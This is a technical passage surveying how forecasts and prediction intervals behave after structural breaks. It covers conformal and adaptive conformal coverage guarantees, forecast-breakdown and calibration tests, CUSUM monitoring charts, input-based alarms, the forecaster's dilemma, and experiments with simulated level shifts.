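Nobody can calculate the terms dᵢ before a break, because each one compares a past error with an error from the new regime. Past data contain no information about the distribution of new errors unless something links the two regimes. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes that the weighted sum is small. For an evaluator, this amounts to assuming that no large break will happen.

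If outcomes become less variable, the old intervals will cover too much instead of too little. Barber and colleagues point out that a forecaster can't tell in advance which to expect.

Giving recent errors more weight speeds up recovery. If an error from j days ago gets weight ρʲ and the data are independent, the loss of coverage k days after a break is at most ρᵏ, provided nothing else has changed since. With ρ = 0.99 and a 90% target, the bound gives no information after 10 days. It guarantees at least 53% coverage after 100 days and 85% after 300. A smaller ρ discounts errors from before the break faster, but the intervals then depend on fewer errors. The method also gives some weight to the next, still unknown error, which it treats as infinite. At ρ = 0.9 this weight exceeds 10%, so every 90% interval is infinite.

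Actual coverage can be much better than the bound. In simulations with two abrupt changes in 2,000 observations, Barber and colleagues measured average coverage of 83.5% for ordinary conformal prediction and 88.4% for a version that gives recent data more weight (ρ = 0.99). Also giving recent data more weight when fitting the model raised coverage to 90.6% and made the intervals about 40% narrower.

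### Why no method can guarantee coverage in an unknown regime

A better bound would not solve the problem. Barber and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the next case comes from a distribution that is nothing like the training data.

A forecaster has to choose her interval before she sees the outcome. For any finite interval, there is a possible regime in which every outcome falls outside it. Her past data are the same whether that regime or a milder one comes next, so she can't use them to tell which is coming. She could meet a 90% target in every possible regime by issuing an infinite interval on a random 90% of days and an empty one on the rest, but those forecasts would be useless.

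The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose a language model gives each of a series of events an 80% chance, and events it rated this way happened 80% of the time in the past. If none of them happen after the break, the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency is 80 percentage points. No correction fitted to data from before the break can rule this out.

A forecaster can get a coverage guarantee if she assumes some link between the regimes. For example, if only the inputs have changed and she knows how much more or less common each has become, she can reweight past cases. If she knows a limit on how far the new distribution is from the old one, she can widen the intervals to cover the worst case within that limit. If conditions have been stable since the break, she can use the errors made after it to set the intervals. She cannot confirm any of these assumptions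 from the pre-break record.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, get around this limit with a weaker guarantee. Their method guarantees the intended share of misses over a long run, however the data change, but not the intended probability of coverage on any given day.

The method replaces the fixed α with a working level αₜ, which changes after each outcome:

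αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. The interval on day t uses the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the past errors. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next interval, while a covered outcome raises αₜ and narrows it slightly. When αₜ is below 0, the interval is infinite.

Gibbs and Candès use a 10% target and a step size of 0.005 in their experiments. Each miss then lowers αₜ by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, and each covered outcome raises it by 0.0005. Suppose the owner forecasts daily, αₜ is 0.1 when the rival opens, and every outcome falls outside its interval. After 22 misses αₜ is 0.001, and the interval is still finite. The 23rd miss lowers αₜ to −0.0035, so the interval on day 24 is infinite. The owner could therefore go more than three weeks without a correct interval.

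The long-run guarantee follows from the same arithmetic. An infinite interval can't miss, so αₜ can never fall below −γ, and by a similar argument it can never rise above 1 + γ. Since the total of all the updates is bounded, the number of misses can't drift far from its target. Over T forecasts,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. The bound places no limit on the miss rate over the first 200 forecasts. It guarantees a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target over 3,620 forecasts, which is about ten years of daily forecasts or five months of hourly ones.

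Because the guarantee relies on infinite intervals, it can hold while the forecasts are useless. Suppose the owner never adds new errors to her list and every error after the break is larger than any on it. After the 23 misses, seven days of infinite intervals bring αₜ back to 0. The next interval uses the largest old error, misses, and lowers αₜ to −0.0045. From then on, nine infinite intervals follow each miss. Long-run coverage is exactly 90%, but no interval after the break is both finite and correct.

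Forecasters usually update the list of past errors. In their stock-market experiment, Gibbs and Candès used the latest 1,250 trading days. If every new error exceeds every old one, a fixed 90% interval built from such a list misses for about 125 days, until new errors make up the top tenth of the list. The adaptive interval starts to reach the new errors after 19 misses.

A larger step size shortens this delay. At γ = 0.05, three misses are enough to make the interval infinite, and the long-run bound falls to 19/T. But a single chance miss in quiet times cuts αₜ from 10% to 5.5%, so the intervals keep changing width unnecessarily.

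Gui and colleagues prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. A forecaster whose intervals had exactly 90% coverage every day would average 100 misses over 1,000 independent days, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. A method that must keep its count closer to 100 than that has to offset chance runs of hits or misses by making its intervals too narrow or too wide. This distortion is necessary whenever a guarantee requires the long-run error to shrink faster than 1/√T. It therefore affects adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size, whose error bound shrinks as 1/T.

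### Average coverage and the next interval

*Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) distinguishes two users of the same intervals. An auditor reviewing a finished quarter wants close to 10% of its intervals to have missed. A dispatcher bidding for the next delivery of electricity needs the next interval to have a 90% chance of covering the price. Intervals that are too wide for half the quarter and too narrow for the other half can satisfy the auditor without ever giving the dispatcher that 90% chance.

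Australia's electricity market moved to settling trades every five minutes on 1 October 2021, and Li followed daily prices in New South Wales for the next 400 days. One adaptive method, which combines several step sizes, had a miss rate within 1.2 percentage points of the 10% target over the whole period. Li then fixed each method's interval width at its value for the 50th forecast and applied it to the remaining 351 days. The best of these fixed widths covered only 45% of those days, against a target of 90%. Li did not test whether the distribution of errors stayed the same throughout those days, so later changes in the market may explain part of the gap.

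The length of the averaging window also affects how well a method appears to handle a crisis. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of Fannie Mae's shares through the 2008 financial crisis. Intervals with a fixed α lost coverage badly, while the adaptive ones stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. But they averaged local coverage over 500 trading days, so 20 consecutive misses would lower it by only 4 percentage points. They also tested 12 stocks and chose to show Fannie Mae and three others because the fixed method had clearly failed on them.

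Average coverage may not show whether a method has identified the regime. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) tested a method that uses predictions of which state the series is in. On one simulated data set, coverage was 90.3% with the correct states and 90.1% when half of them were wrong, although the errors made the intervals wider.

### Measured coverage around abrupt changes

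Li also measured how intervals fare when nobody updates them. For nine changes that a market operator, regulator or central bank had announced in advance, Li fixed a 90% interval just before the change and counted how many later outcomes fell inside it:

| Announced change | Start | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute settlement, Australia | October 2021 | 206 of 400 (51.5%) |
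| Federal Reserve decision, US | March 2022 | 264 of 400 (66.0%) |
| Redesign of the real-time market, Texas | December 2025 | 90 of 117 (76.9%) |
| New offer cap, Texas | January 2022 | 354 of 400 (88.5%) |
| Second change to reserve pricing, Texas | March 2020 | 357 of 400 (89.3%) |
| New market price cap, Australia | July 2025 | 246 of 275 (89.5%) |
| First change to reserve pricing, Texas | March 2019 | 360 of 400 (90.0%) |
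| New reserve pricing, PJM market, US | October 2022 | 392 of 400 (98.0%) |
| New administered price cap, Australia | December 2022 | 396 of 400 (99.0%) |

Coverage stayed within two points of the target in four cases, fell far below it in three and rose well above it in two. All nine intervals had the same nominal coverage beforehand, so a user could not have used it to predict which would fail. The announced change may not have caused each failure, since other events could have affected coverage during the 400 days.

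Simulations allow a cleaner comparison because the experimenter controls the break. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), split conformal prediction with a 90% target covered about 84% of outcomes in a series with an abrupt shift, while adaptive conformal inference stayed near 90%. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* simulated a jump in intercept and noise that lowered split conformal coverage to 52.3%, while adaptive coverage was 90.0%. The paper also tested both methods on 48 real economic and financial series, many of which included the inflation surge of 2021–23. Split conformal coverage averaged 78.1%, with a low of 52.4%, and adaptive coverage averaged 88.4%, with a low of 79.5%.

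All of these figures are averages over a whole test period. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2025) defines recovery time as the number of steps coverage takes to return to its nominal level after a change. In its simulations, the relation between inputs and outcome changes abruptly at step 251 of 1,000. Existing adaptive methods averaged between 90.5% and 95.8% coverage over the run, above the 90% target, although their local coverage was slow to settle after the change. For the share price of the insurer AIG, coverage dropped sharply around September 2008 and recovered gradually.

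Jun and Ohn's own method recalculates all past errors with the latest version of the model, and its coverage stayed nearly constant through the AIG collapse. The method depends on a shortcut that holds for certain regression methods, so it does not extend directly to most neural networks. They measure local coverage as an average over 250 steps. 100 steps after a break, 150 of those steps still come from before it, so the average understates the drop in coverage.

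Li's simulations avoid this smoothing by calculating the true coverage of each interval. After a mean shift of five standard deviations, the 50th interval from standard adaptive conformal inference was 8.1 percentage points away from 90% on average, and the best of its four variants was 5.2 points away. A method that restarted at the break, discarding all earlier errors, was 3.5 points away. For independent errors, Li proves that the average distance under this restart shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of errors since the break, and that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many errors. With a fixed step size, the distance for adaptive conformal inference levelled off. In a simulation with a smaller shift, its intervals were still 7.8 points from the target on average after 5,000 forecasts, because αₜ keeps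 changing.

Restarting requires the forecaster to know or detect when the break happened. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) resets the interval when recent coverage strays too far from the target, so it can reset late or when there was no break. Unnecessary restarts also worsen coverage. Li restarted the intervals for US Treasury yields after each of 38 Federal Reserve decisions, most of which changed little. Ten days after a decision, the restarted intervals' coverage was 12.8 points from the target on average, compared with 6.8 to 8.8 for the methods that never restarted.

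Recovering coverage can also make prediction intervals less precise. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that adaptive methods restored coverage after an abrupt shift mainly by widening all their intervals, including those for cases that were still easy to predict.

Every adaptive method also depends on timely feedback. On the 48 economic series, the average coverage of one of the more elaborate adaptive methods fell from 86.8% for forecasts one step ahead to 78.6% for forecasts twelve steps ahead, where each outcome scores a forecast made twelve steps earlier. *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, forecasts of university admissions in Vietnam before and after a reform in 2025. Intervals calibrated on 2024 had 89.3% coverage that year and 74.6% the next. Their average width fell from 65.6 to 51.2, while the average forecast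 error rose from 11.3 to 18.5. The model that set their width relied on how closely programs had filled their quotas the year before, and 2024 had been an unusually orderly year. Admissions happen once a year, so an adaptive method could not have begun to correct the intervals until the following round.

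## Statistical tests that find a breakdown in a forecast record

Most forecasting systems have no coverage guarantee, so evaluators have to judge them by their records. Once outcomes from a new period arrive, evaluators can test whether the errors have changed by more than chance would explain. The result can depend on how much of the record they average over.

### Errors that cancel over a long record

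Economists call forecasts rational if their errors average zero and nothing that the forecaster knew beforehand would have predicted them. The usual test starts with a regression of the error on the forecast itself:

yₜ₊ₕ − ŷₜ₊ₕ = α + βŷₜ₊ₕ + uₜ₊ₕ

h is the number of periods ahead, and u is the part of the error the regression does not explain. If β is zero and α is not, the forecasts are too high or too low by a constant amount. If β is not zero, the error depends on how high the forecast was. The evaluator estimates α and β from the whole record and tests whether they are jointly zero.

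Rossi ran this test on the inflation forecasts that the Federal Reserve and the panel of professional forecasters made two quarters ahead. The p-values were 0.81 and 0.80. The test found no sign of bias because the underprediction of the 1970s cancelled out the overprediction of the next two decades.

A rolling-window version of the test avoids the cancellation. The evaluator runs the same regression in every window of a chosen length and keeps the largest test statistic. She compares it with a critical value calculated for the largest of many statistics, which is higher than the usual one. Without this adjustment she would find false failures too often, because 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false rejection. Even with the higher critical value, the rolling test rejects rationality for both the Federal Reserve and the professionals.

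Suppose the shop owner with the thermometer forecasts, on average, 10 bottles too few for 100 days and then 10 too many for the next 100. Her average error over the 200 days is about zero. In a 50-day window from either half, the average error is 10 bottles with a standard error of 15/√50, or 2.1 bottles, so the bias is nearly five standard errors from zero.

Short windows contain few forecasts and give noisy estimates, while long ones can mix good and bad periods. The method is also retrospective, since a window of 40 quarters centred on a break is not complete until five years after the break.

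Comparisons between two forecasters have the same problem. For monthly changes in the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar, Rossi compares a forecast of no change with one based on the difference in interest rates. Their mean squared errors over the whole record are 0.0245 and 0.0249, and ordinary tests find no significant difference. A rolling test of the difference in squared errors shows that the interest-rate forecast was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, plot a similar comparison for US inflation. The Federal Reserve was more accurate than professional forecasters for most of the 1970s and 1980s, but they caught up and eventually overtook it in the 1990s and 2000s. Someone choosing between them in 1990 based on past accuracy would have picked the Federal Reserve, just before it lost its lead.

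### Comparing new losses with old ones

A forecaster can be unbiased and still do much worse than before, for instance if her errors double in size. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, therefore test the loss instead of the error. For each forecast they calculate a "surprise loss", the difference between the loss on the new outcome and the average loss on the data used to fit the model:

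surprise lossₜ₊ₕ = Lₜ₊ₕ − L̄ₜ

They average the surprise losses over n forecasts and divide by an estimate of the average's standard error:

t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂

If t exceeds 1.645, the test finds a forecast breakdown at the 5% level. The forecaster can keep the model fixed or refit it each period on a rolling or growing sample. The estimate σ̂ depends on this choice and allows for correlation between successive losses. The test is one-sided because most users don't mind a loss that is lower than expected. An investor might, because more precise forecasts than expected would have justified a different portfolio.

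The shop owner with the thermometer has an average squared error of 225 before the rival opens and 3,825 afterwards. The surprise loss is 3,600, which the test would normally detect within days. If customers' response to heat halves instead, her average squared error rises only to 325. Individual squared errors vary so much that she would need roughly two months of daily forecasts for an even chance of detecting the change.

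Overfitting can produce a positive surprise loss without any break. Fitting chooses the parameters that minimise the loss on past data, so the loss on those data understates the loss to expect on new data. If the owner estimates her two coefficients from 30 days of records, her average squared error will be about 210 on those days and 240 on new ones, even though the variance of the random variation stays at 225. Giacomini and Rossi propose a correction that removes this effect.

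Older tests for structural breaks refit the model on each part of the data and compare the results. Most of them can't distinguish a change in the coefficients from a change in the distribution of the inputs. The forecast breakdown test avoids this problem because it never refits the model for the comparison. It is less sensitive than the older tests to a single permanent change in the coefficients, but it can be more sensitive to repeated breaks that the forecaster keeps ignoring. This tradeoff suits an evaluator who cares about accuracy, because a break in the coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy.

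Giacomini and Rossi also related the surprise losses to economic conditions that might predict the next breakdown. They examined the Phillips curve, a model that forecasts inflation from unemployment, using US data and found some evidence of a breakdown. Inflation volatility and changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour helped explain it.

### Benchmarks for pretrained models

The breakdown test needs the loss on the data used to fit the model, and a pretrained system usually has no such figure. A language model's training loss measures how well it predicts text, which is only weakly informative about its Brier score on elections. A time-series foundation model may not have been trained on the series being forecast, or may have been trained on it and partly memorised it. A large network can also fit its training data so closely that its training loss is a poor predictor of its loss on other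 data.

Research on monitoring deployed models provides a substitute benchmark. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) compares a model's loss after deployment with its "source risk", the expected loss on data from the original distribution. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes the benchmark as performance under nominal conditions, where the model is known to work satisfactorily. For a pretrained forecaster, an evaluator can estimate the source risk from forecasts made after the end of the training data and before the suspected break. The model can't have memorised those outcomes, so overfitting does not distort the benchmark.

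Suppose that a language model has an average Brier score of 0.16 on 200 such questions and 0.21 on 100 questions from after the break, and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the difference is

0.2 × √(1/200 + 1/100) ≈ 0.024

so the increase of 0.05 is about two standard errors, enough to reject at the 5% level. But the new questions may simply be harder. A calibrated forecaster who says 80% expects a Brier score of 0.16, and one who says 70% expects 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the model had moved from 80% to 70% because it recognised that the world had become less predictable, the whole increase would be consistent with perfect calibration.

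The evaluator can separate the two explanations by comparing each Brier score with p(1 − p), the score expected if the forecaster's probability p is correct. This tests for forecast failure because it measures accuracy against expected accuracy, and it needs no earlier record. If the average score rises but does not exceed the average of p(1 − p), the model has become less accurate by an amount its probabilities already implied. A user may still want to know about that loss, but it is a much less serious fault than unjustified confidence.

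People who monitor a system want to repeat the test whenever new outcomes arrive. If they apply an ordinary 5% test each time, they will eventually get a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* uses confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so they can check as often as they like without raising the overall chance of a false alarm. Its method also ignores benign shifts, in which the data change but the model's performance does not get substantially worse.

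This approach usually compares the benchmark with a running risk, the average loss since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a break. If the shop's owner has monitored her forecasts for 1,000 quiet days when the rival opens, the running average of her squared error takes 67 days to double, ignoring random variation. An average over the latest 50 days would double in four days. Restarting the average regularly, or using a method that gives old evidence less influence, therefore gives a faster warning.

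### Testing the whole forecast distribution

Forecasters who issue a full distribution allow a more thorough test. For each outcome, the evaluator calculates the probability that the forecast had assigned to values at or below it. Economists call this the probability integral transform, or PIT:

uₜ = Fₜ(yₜ)

If the forecasts are right, these values should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so 5% should fall below 0.05, half below 0.5, and so on. For forecasts one step ahead, they should also be independent of each other.

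The way PIT values depart from a uniform distribution helps identify what has gone wrong. Suppose the shop owner without a thermometer forecasts a normal distribution with mean 200 and standard deviation 25. A day with sales of 241 has a PIT value of 0.95. After the rival opens, an average day with sales of 140 has a value of 0.008, so the values bunch near 0. If sales had instead become more erratic around the same mean, the values would bunch at both ends. Bunching in the middle would mean the forecast intervals were too wide.

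A coarser version of the test works for language models that give only a few quantiles. Quantiles at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% divide the range of possible values into six intervals, which should contain 10%, 15%, 25%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the outcomes, from lowest to highest.

An ordinary calibration test measures how far the whole set of PIT values is from uniform. Errors in different periods can cancel here too, since values that bunch near 0 in one decade and near 1 in the next can look roughly uniform when pooled with the rest. Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan developed a version that also checks for departures from uniformity within parts of the record. When Rossi applies it to the professionals' distributions for US output growth a year ahead, the test rejects correct calibration at the 5% level and dates the instability to the first quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis.

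The ordinary test also rejects calibration in this case, with a statistic of 1.70 against a critical value of 0.73. The professionals' distributions had been too optimistic in both the 2001 recession and that of 2007–09, so the errors were in the same direction and did not cancel out. The robust test also shows when calibration failed. Without that date, an evaluator would know only that it had failed sometime between the late 1990s and the 2010s, and could not tell whether the forecasts were usable in normal times. Rossi's plot of the distributions suggests that they generally were.

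A forecaster who repeats the long-run distribution every quarter can pass this test, like other calibration checks, so evaluators should use it together with a proper score.

### Monitoring with a cumulative-sum chart

The tests described so far work best in hindsight. Someone who relies on a system needs to learn of a break soon after it happens, because they keep getting bad forecasts while they wait for more evidence.

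A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a standard tool for this problem in factories. The user divides each forecast error by its usual standard deviation to get a standardised error z, assuming that the usual mean is zero. She then keeps two running totals:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

The slack k pulls both totals back towards zero while errors are ordinary. After a shift larger than k, one total tends to grow with each observation. The test raises an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold h.

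Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives the chart from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are with and without a shift. If the errors are normal and the suspected shift is δ standard deviations, each standardized error z adds δ(z − δ/2) to the logarithm of the ratio. The chart is therefore a running total of the evidence for a shift, and the natural slack, the amount subtracted from each error, is half the shift the user wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, states that this choice gives the shortest delay in detecting that shift of any chart with the same false alarm rate.

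*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through 15 simulated measurements. The first seven come from a process with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and the mean then rises to about 56.5. None of the 15 values is more than three standard deviations from 50, so checking each value separately against that limit raises no alarm. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the upper total rises from 4.98 at the eleventh measurement to 5.91 at the twelfth, which triggers an alarm on the fifth measurement after the shift. The chapter's formula estimates the new mean at 55.2. This is somewhat low because the formula uses the 11 measurements since the total was last zero, six of which came before the shift.

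The threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. For k = 0.5 and independent normal errors, a good approximation with b = h + 1.166 is

average time between false alarms ≈ eᵇ − b − 1

average delay for a shift of one standard deviation ≈ 2(b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ)

which gives the following figures, in numbers of forecasts:

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
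|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 169 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 469 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 1,290 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 9,560 | 16.3 |

For h = 5, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives more exact averages of 465 forecasts between false alarms and 10.4 forecasts to detect the shift. Raising the threshold by one unit makes false alarms a little under three times as rare and adds only two forecasts to the delay. The delay grows by two because the total rises by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per forecast after the shift. False alarms become much rarer because, when there has been no shift, the chance of an upward run falls exponentially with its height.

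With daily forecasts, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 15 months and detects a breakdown after ten days. During that delay, a 90% prediction interval covers about 74% of outcomes. A user who can investigate an alarm with little effort might prefer a threshold of 4. Someone whose only response is to shut down an automated system might choose 8 and accept six more days of poor coverage.

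A rule that sounds an alarm when one error exceeds three standard deviations does much worse on a shift of this size. It gives a false alarm every 370 forecasts and takes 44 forecasts to detect the shift. The simple rule is quicker than the CUSUM for very large shifts, so many users run both. The rival's arrival moves the thermometer owner's errors by four standard deviations, a shift that the simple rule detects after 1.2 forecasts on average and the CUSUM after 2.0.

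If a user knows in advance that a reform takes effect on Monday, she can restart both of the chart's totals at h/2 instead of zero. For h = 5, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 forecasts to 6.4, if the shift happens immediately. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 forecasts to 430.

These figures hold only if the errors are independent and their mean and standard deviation are known. If the user's estimate of the standard deviation is 10% too low, false alarms at h = 5 come about every 195 forecasts instead of every 469. Forecasts for several periods ahead have overlapping horizons, so a single surprise can affect several successive errors and push the total over the threshold. The delay also counts only forecasts whose outcomes are known, so a language model that answers questions about events six months away could make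 bad forecasts for half a year before the first error appears on the chart.

A forecaster who detects a break may still not know how to improve her forecasts. In their 2014 review, Giacomini and Rossi report that refitting a model to the data after a detected break tends not to work well in practice. The estimated date may be wrong, and the few observations since the break give imprecise coefficients. Suppose the mean has shifted by δ and the forecaster has ten observations from after the shift, each with variance σ². Keeping the old mean adds δ² to her expected squared error, and estimating a new one adds σ²/10. Refitting therefore lowers her expected error if the shift is larger than about a third of a standard deviation and raises it if the shift is smaller.

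### Alarms based on inputs alone

Forecasters can sometimes detect unfamiliar conditions from a model's inputs before the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single input is the number of standard deviations from its mean. For several inputs, it also accounts for their correlations, so a combination of ordinary values can be far from the training data if those values rarely occurred together. The test flags a combination when its distance exceeds a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of distances in the training data.

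Xue (2026), in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, built such an alarm into a forecasting model and called it a falsification test. The model combines a relation that Xue expected to last, such as electricity prices rising with net load (demand minus wind and solar output), with a learned correction that uses short-term patterns in the training period. When the alarm sounds, the model shrinks the correction and relies on that relation.

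Xue tested it on simulated data and on hourly German electricity prices from 2012 to 2017. Average wind and solar output rose by 2.94 standard deviations between the early data and the shifted period. The table shows mean squared errors before and after the shift, averaged over five training runs. PatchTST is a widely used neural network for time series.

| Model | Simulated, before | Simulated, after | German prices, before | German prices, after |
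|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part model with the alarm | 0.022 | 0.095 | 0.141 | 0.178 |
| Two-part model without the alarm | 0.018 | 0.330 | 0.142 | 0.424 |
| PatchTST | 0.044 | 0.283 | 0.298 | 0.417 |
| Share of cases in which the alarm sounded | 3.8% | 100% | 0.5% | 98.4% |

The alarm reduced accuracy only slightly in familiar conditions and cut the error after the shift by more than half in both experiments. Results from before the shift were almost no help in predicting this improvement. On the German data, the two-part models with and without the alarm had nearly the same error before the shift. In a separate simulated comparison of 96 neural-network configurations, Xue found a rank correlation of only 0.08 between error on historical validation data and error after the shift.

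The experiment worked because the relation between inputs and outcome held even as the inputs changed. The correlation between daily changes in price and daily changes in net load stayed between 0.76 and 0.81 throughout the six years. As a result, the test raised the alarm at the right time, and the model could fall back on a relation that was still reliable.

An alarm of this kind depends only on the inputs, so it can't detect a location shift that leaves their distribution unchanged. At a 95% threshold, it sounds on 5% of days both before and after the break. In the shop example, the rival takes 60 sales a day without affecting the temperature, so an alarm based on temperature gives no warning. In the German market, a jump in fuel costs could raise prices at every level of demand, wind and sunshine. The four inputs to Xue's alarm would look normal, and the relation that the model falls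 back on would be out of date.

Adding past outcomes to the alarm's inputs helps, but then the alarm is no longer faster than one that monitors forecast errors. If the shop's alarm used the previous day's sales, it would have about a two-thirds chance of sounding on the rival's second day, once the first day's poor sales were known.

Input alarms can also sound when forecasts are still good. If the climate warms by 5 °C and customers respond to heat as before, the thermometer alarm sounds on 17% of days instead of 5%, although the owner's equation still works as well. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a method for avoiding such false warnings by looking for changes in the distribution of errors instead of inputs. But the method doesn't observe outcomes, so it has to infer the errors from the inputs, using a relation that a break may have changed. An input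 alarm is best used as an early warning alongside a chart of actual errors.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a crisis, people looking for who predicted it may examine only the forecasts for that crisis. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can make the best available forecaster look worse than a reckless one.

Suppose a financial crisis happens in 10 of 100 years and nobody can predict which years. An honest forecaster gives a 10% probability every year, and a doomsayer gives 90%. Over all 100 years, their average Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.73. In the 10 crisis years alone, the honest forecaster scores 0.81 and the doomsayer 0.01. If evaluators score only the crisis years, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict a crisis every year.

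The same thing happens with numerical forecasts. Lerch and colleagues simulate an outcome that is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and random noise with variance 2/3. The best possible forecast is μ, and an "extremist" always forecasts μ + 2.5. Over all cases, the best forecast has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors are 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist appears better. The ranking also reverses under the CRPS, which evaluates the whole forecast distribution. The best forecast scores 0.46 and the extremist 2.05 over all cases, but in the top 5% they score 0.96 and 0.79.

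This happens because very high outcomes are usually due in large part to luck, which no forecaster could have known. When the outcome is 2, the best forecast averages only 0.67, because noise typically accounts for the remaining two-thirds. A good forecast therefore looks too cautious whenever an evaluator selects cases with extreme outcomes. The effect is weaker when the outcome is more predictable, and with very little noise the best forecast also scores best on extreme cases.

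Weighting the scores by outcome doesn't solve the problem. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y), where y is the outcome, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a distribution proportional to w(y) times the one she believes. If the weight is 1 for crises and 0 for everything else, she gets the best expected score by reporting that a crisis is certain.

A simple remedy is to group cases by forecast instead of outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts the average sales of about 10,000 items. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so anyone who looks only at those items will conclude that the forecasts were too high. But all the items with a forecast of about five should have average sales of about five, and a significant difference is evidence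 of a real fault. Evaluators can apply the same principle to weather models by examining the cases in which a model predicted a record.

Evaluators who care most about extremes can also use a score that gives them more weight and remains proper. The threshold-weighted CRPS applies the weight to the thresholds in the integral instead of the outcome:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

If the shop's owner cares about days with sales above 250 bottles, she can set w to 1 above 250 and to 0 below. Ordinary days still count, because a forecaster who gives a high probability of exceeding 250 loses points on every day that sales stay below it. The censored likelihood score is similar. It uses the full forecast density when the outcome is above the threshold, and otherwise only the forecast probability of staying below it. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, both scores ranked the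 best forecast first and the extremist far behind.

These scores still provide little information about rare events. In the same simulation, the best forecast had a threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.018, and a forecast that ignored μ had 0.019. Lerch and colleagues also found that tests using the ordinary logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the density the forecast gave the outcome, often had more power to identify the better forecast than tests using the weighted scores. Part of the reason is that when one of two competing distributions is the true one, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods over all the data, so leaving out ordinary cases loses evidence.

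An evaluator who studies performance after a structural break has to select part of the record. She can avoid the forecaster's dilemma by using the date of a change in a law or market rule to choose the period, and scoring every forecast in it, because that selection doesn't depend on the outcomes. If she instead picks the months in which prices moved most and calls them the break, she is selecting by outcome, which gives an advantage to a system that always exaggerates price moves.

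## Experiments with artificial breaks and simulated worlds

An evaluator who inserts a break into a simulated series knows when it happened and how large it was, so she doesn't have to decide which part of a record to call a break. She can also run the forecaster on the same series without the break, and the difference in error between the two runs is the effect of the break. A real crisis doesn't allow this comparison, because forecasts may have got worse at the time for unrelated reasons. A newly simulated series also can't have appeared in a model's training data, so leakage isn't a concern. But a simulated break has only the features its designer gave it, and a real one may be easier or harder to cope with.

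### The same series with and without a level shift

A simulator builds each series from a stream of random numbers. If inserting a break uses up some of those numbers, the rest of the series changes too, and the evaluator is left comparing two unrelated series. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that gives the series and each kind of disturbance separate random streams, so that switching a break on or off leaves the underlying series unchanged.

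The experiment used 300 simulated monthly series of 12 years each, and a second version of each series with one lasting jump of three standard deviations at a chosen date. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions, and the experiment ran five times. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS fits exponential smoothing models, which adjust their estimate of the current level after every observation. NHITS is a small neural network that took the latest 18 months as input in this test.

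| Method | History it uses | Effect of a break before the forecast starts |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal Naive | Last 12 months | None, unless the break falls within those 12 months |
| AutoETS | Whole series | A small cost for any break at least six months old |
| NHITS | Last 18 months | Large if the break falls within those 18 months, almost none if it is older |

Suppose the jump came six months before the forecasts begin. Seasonal Naive copies six months from before the jump, six from after it, and the first six again, so 12 of its 18 forecasts are wrong by the full three standard deviations. AutoETS did far better than the other two methods in this case because its estimated level had already moved most of the way to the new level. It is a robust device in this respect, though old breaks still make it slightly less accurate because they remain in the data it fits.

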